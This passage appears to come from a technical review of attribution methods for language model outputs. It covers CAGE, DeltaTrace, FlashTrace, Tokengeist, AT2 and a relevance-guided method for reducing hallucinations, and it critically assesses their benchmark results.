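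Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on Llama 2-7B without its multi-sink mechanism, which collects the positive position relevance separately in each layer. The first measure fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and the error rose from 6.52 to 7.12, still below AttnLRP's 7.63. In the removal test, the reduced version was worse than AttnLRP on both measures. PA-LRP's advantage therefore depends heavily on how it adds up the relevance. Bakish and colleagues do not report results for AttnLRP with the same positive-only sum and no position relevance, which would be a useful control.

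## Attributing long generated answers

The methods so far explain one output at a time, usually the next token. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and the model generates each one from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. Each generated token therefore has its own attribution, which covers both.

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has three boxes of four pens and gives away five. The model writes "She starts with 12 pens" and then answers "7". An attribution for "7" may give most of its score to "12". That could be accurate, but "12" is the model's own text, so the user learns little about which parts of the prompt mattered. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan et al., 2026) describes this as a common failure of existing tools on long reasoning.

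AttnLRP has this problem too. The model reads "12" back in as an embedding, and the backward pass stops at embeddings. Some relevance can still reach "three" and "four" through attention, but it can't pass through the step where the model chose "12". Attributing that choice requires a separate backward pass from the logit of "12" at that step.

### A matrix of token-to-token scores

The token-to-token attribution matrix $W$ has a row and a column for each token of the prompt and the answer, numbered in order. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ in the attribution for generated token $i$. The row for a generated token has nonzero entries only for earlier tokens, and the rows for prompt tokens are zero because the model did not generate them.

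Take a prompt with two tokens, A and B. The model writes an intermediate token T and then its answer, and the scores in each row are non-negative and sum to one:

| Generated token | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Passing T's share back to the prompt gives B a score of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and A a score of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. The usual shortcut is to ignore the column for T, which leaves 0.2 for A and nothing for B, so the explanation omits the more important token.

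With many intermediate tokens, one has to add up every path from the answer back to the prompt:

$$M = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

$W^2$ covers the paths with one intermediate token, $W^3$ those with two, and so on. The sum is finite because every step leads to an earlier token. Attention rollout multiplies matrices in a similar way, but across layers instead of generated tokens.

Filling in the matrix takes a lot of computation for long answers, because even a gradient-based method needs at least one backward pass per generated token. Pan and colleagues report that their method FlashTrace is over 130 times faster than existing methods, and that tracing importance back even one step through the reasoning makes the attributions more faithful.

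### CAGE

CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, applies this path calculation to the scores of any existing attribution method. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduced it in December 2025. The procedure is:

1. Attribute every generated token to all the tokens before it.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum.
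3. Calculate $M$ and add up the rows for the part of the answer to be explained.
4. Report the scores of the prompt tokens.

The experiments used whole sentences instead of tokens to save computation. They covered Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and five base methods. Three of the methods alter the text. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text markers and measures the drop in log-probability. Context length probing (CLP) measures the change in the whole output distribution, and ReAGent substitutes words predicted by another model. The other two methods are integrated gradients and integrated gradients multiplied by attention weights.

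In the first of three datasets, Facts, the model has to repeat three of nine claims from its prompt. Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and MoreHopQA has questions that require combining facts from a long passage.

The table compares each base method with and without CAGE. Coverage (higher is better) is averaged over the four models on Math. The deletion score (lower is better) is the area under the output-probability curve as the top-ranked sentences are removed, measured for Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA.

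| Base method | Coverage, base | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, base | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| CLP | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Perturbation | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline figures are gains in coverage of 40% on average and 134% at most. Most of the average gain comes from ReAGent and perturbation. With integrated gradients, the average gain was only about 4%.

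Coverage is also a poor measure. It counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would be if the relevant sentences split the score equally. In the paper's example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would have perfect coverage. CAGE tends to spread scores over more sentences, which this measure favors.

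The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE improved on the base method in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on MoreHopQA and Facts and 16% on Math.

### What normalized, non-negative scores leave out

Dividing each row by its sum discards the size of the scores. Raw scores of 2 and 1 become two thirds and one third, and so do raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01. The normalized scores therefore add up to 1 both for a number copied from the prompt and for a filler word that the model would have written after almost any prompt. An answer that comes mostly from what the model learned in training is also attributed entirely to the prompt.

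Clipping negative scores to zero can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the raw scores for T are 3 for B and −2 for A, so A made T less likely. Without clipping, A's score for the answer is $0.2 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -1.4$ and B's is 2.4. With clipping, all of T's score goes to B, so A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.8, and A appears to support the answer.

CAGE clips scores because they can otherwise grow without limit or keep changing sign over many steps. In the same example, the scores of −1.4 and 2.4 already exceed one in magnitude after a single intermediate step. The paper tested clipping and normalization on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B. Using perturbation scores, the deletion result was 0.186 with both, 0.212 with clipping alone and 0.214 with neither. For attention × integrated gradients, the values were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so normalizing made little difference there.

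Multiplying shares also assumes that the answer uses all of an intermediate step. If the model writes "Ann has 3 pens and Bob has 5" and then answers a question about Bob, a sentence-level path also credits the prompt's statement about Ann. ALTI-Logit has the same weakness inside the network, where it passes on fixed shares of a mixed vector.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the signs by explaining a different quantity. They replace the chosen prompt tokens with end-of-text markers, keep the response fixed, and measure how much its total log-probability changes. They then divide this change among the tokens, working backward through the model with the values from both runs. For an attention weight $P$ and a value $V$ with product $Y$, the rule is

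$$\Delta Y = \bar P\,\Delta V + \bar V\,\Delta P$$

where $\Delta$ is the change between the two runs and a bar marks the average of the two. If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the value from 1 to 4, the product rises by 1.4, of which 0.9 goes to the value and 0.5 to the weight. AttnLRP would split the product equally whatever the changes were.

DeltaTrace needs no path calculation because it explains the whole response at once. In the pens example, masking "four" makes "12" less likely, which counts directly toward the score of "four". Masking "four" may hardly affect "7", since "12" is still in the text. CAGE is better for explaining the final answer alone.

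On 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the lowest on the other three. AttnLRP did worse than FlashTrace on all 13. On MoreHopQA, for instance, the scores were 0.070 for DeltaTrace, 0.128 for FlashTrace and 0.286 for AttnLRP. The test favors DeltaTrace because it measures the effect of removing tokens, which DeltaTrace is designed to explain. Still, AttnLRP's strong results on single words evidently don't carry over to long responses.

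### Tracing a claim through a conversation

The same problem arises in conversations where a model calls tools and later summarizes the results. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promised a full refund from the customer's travel insurance. A single attribution pass pointed to the previous turn, which confirmed the cancellation but had nothing to do with insurance. The relevant information was the customer's health reason and an insurance record from much earlier.

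Tokengeist picks the three highest-scoring earlier turns. If the assistant wrote any of them, it attributes those turns in the same way, repeating the process until it reaches text from the user or the system. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. The scores can come from attention, including a plain average over all heads.

However, these figures don't measure faithfulness, because the reference answers record where information came from rather than what the model relied on. Language models produced those answers, with some human checking. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and the attention weights came from a different model, so the weights can help locate a source but can't show how GPT-4.1 used it.

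### Fitting attention weights to the effects of removal

Attention weights can also serve as inputs to a predictor. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that heads differ greatly in how useful they are. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in its answer, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words.

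Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to $s$, averaged over the generated tokens being explained. Suppose one head gives 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B, and another gives 0.2 to A and 0.7 to B. A plain average gives both tokens 0.4. With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.64.

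The coefficients come from experiments on the model:

1. Take a prompt and the response that the model wrote.
2. Remove each piece of the context with probability one half, by blocking attention to it in every layer.
3. Record the new probability of a sentence from the response.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining pieces correlates as closely as possible with this probability, on a logit scale.

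Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which required about 64,000 forward passes. They do this only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute attention weights it did not store.

AT2 was tested on summaries and question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on attributing a reasoning model's final response to its earlier thoughts. One measure was the fall in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring pieces. The other was the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over many random removals. AT2 beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to each response, which takes at least 32 forward passes each time. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked nearly as well as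 those trained on the task itself.

AT2 scores also helped the model answer HotpotQA questions, which come with several passages, most of them irrelevant. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved its answers more than selecting passages by average attention did.

These results don't show that raw attention maps are faithful. AT2 learned how much weight to give each head by removing text and measuring the result, and a heat map doesn't include that information. Averaging the same attention weights without it gave quite inaccurate attributions for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2's coefficients also don't necessarily identify the heads that cause the output. AT2 could give a large coefficient to a head that adds almost nothing to the output, because that head attends to the same sentence as heads that do matter.

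Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 inherits some limits of attention weights. The scores for a position are still the same whichever word the model writes there. And because the scores are added together, they can't represent two sentences that matter only in combination.

Other researchers have used the same approach. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* fits a predictor to attention features from models that reason about images, on the grounds that raw attention maps lack causal validity.

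### Using relevance while the model writes

Models that accept images or sound sometimes describe things that aren't there. One suspected reason is that they rely too much on text and too little on the image or sound. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, from May 2026, uses AttnLRP during generation to make the model rely more on the image or sound. The method is called LIME but is unrelated to the word-replacement method of the same name.

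Before writing each token, the program runs AttnLRP from the logit of that token. It then makes small changes $\Delta$ to the keys and values in every layer so as to lower

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\ln\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\Delta \,\|\, p)$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of input token $i$, $\mathcal P$ is the set of image or sound tokens, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are fixed settings. The first term rewards relevance on the tokens in $\mathcal P$, and the second keeps the new output distribution $p_\Delta$ close to the original $p$. After up to seven rounds of adjustment, the model generates its token and the program discards the changes.

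The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image model. MemVR is a competing method that changes hidden states without using relevance. The question test uses questions about whether a given object is in the picture. The middle columns come from image descriptions.

| Method | Correct answers to object questions | Sentences with a false object | False share of objects named | Real objects named | Slowdown |
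|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.8% | 52.0% | 15.8% | 75.2% | 1× |
| MemVR | 86.9% | 46.6% | 13.0% | 80.8% | 1.04× |
| Relevance method | 87.9% | 42.7% | 13.0% | 72.0% | 9.4× |

The relevance method clearly reduced hallucination, but its descriptions also left out more real objects. MemVR's descriptions contained the same share of false objects and more real ones, and it ran almost as fast as the unmodified model. The relevance method also raised Qwen2-Audio-7B's accuracy on questions about whether a recording contains a certain sound, from 56.2% to 63.4% in the easiest of three settings.

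The share of relevance on image tokens rose from 10% to 17% in LLaVA. This alone is weak evidence that the model relied more on the image, because the program was optimizing that share.

A control experiment is more informative. Increasing the relevance of image tokens raised accuracy from 83.2% to 90.4%, while doing the same for randomly chosen tokens barely changed it (83.4%) and reversing the objective lowered it to 82.7%. The choice of tokens therefore mattered. However, every question was about an object in the picture, so the correct answer was always yes. The model may have missed fewer real objects or just said yes more often, and the experiment did not test whether it invented fewer objects. The experiments also did not replace AttnLRP with a simpler score such as gradient × input, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on AttnLRP's rules.
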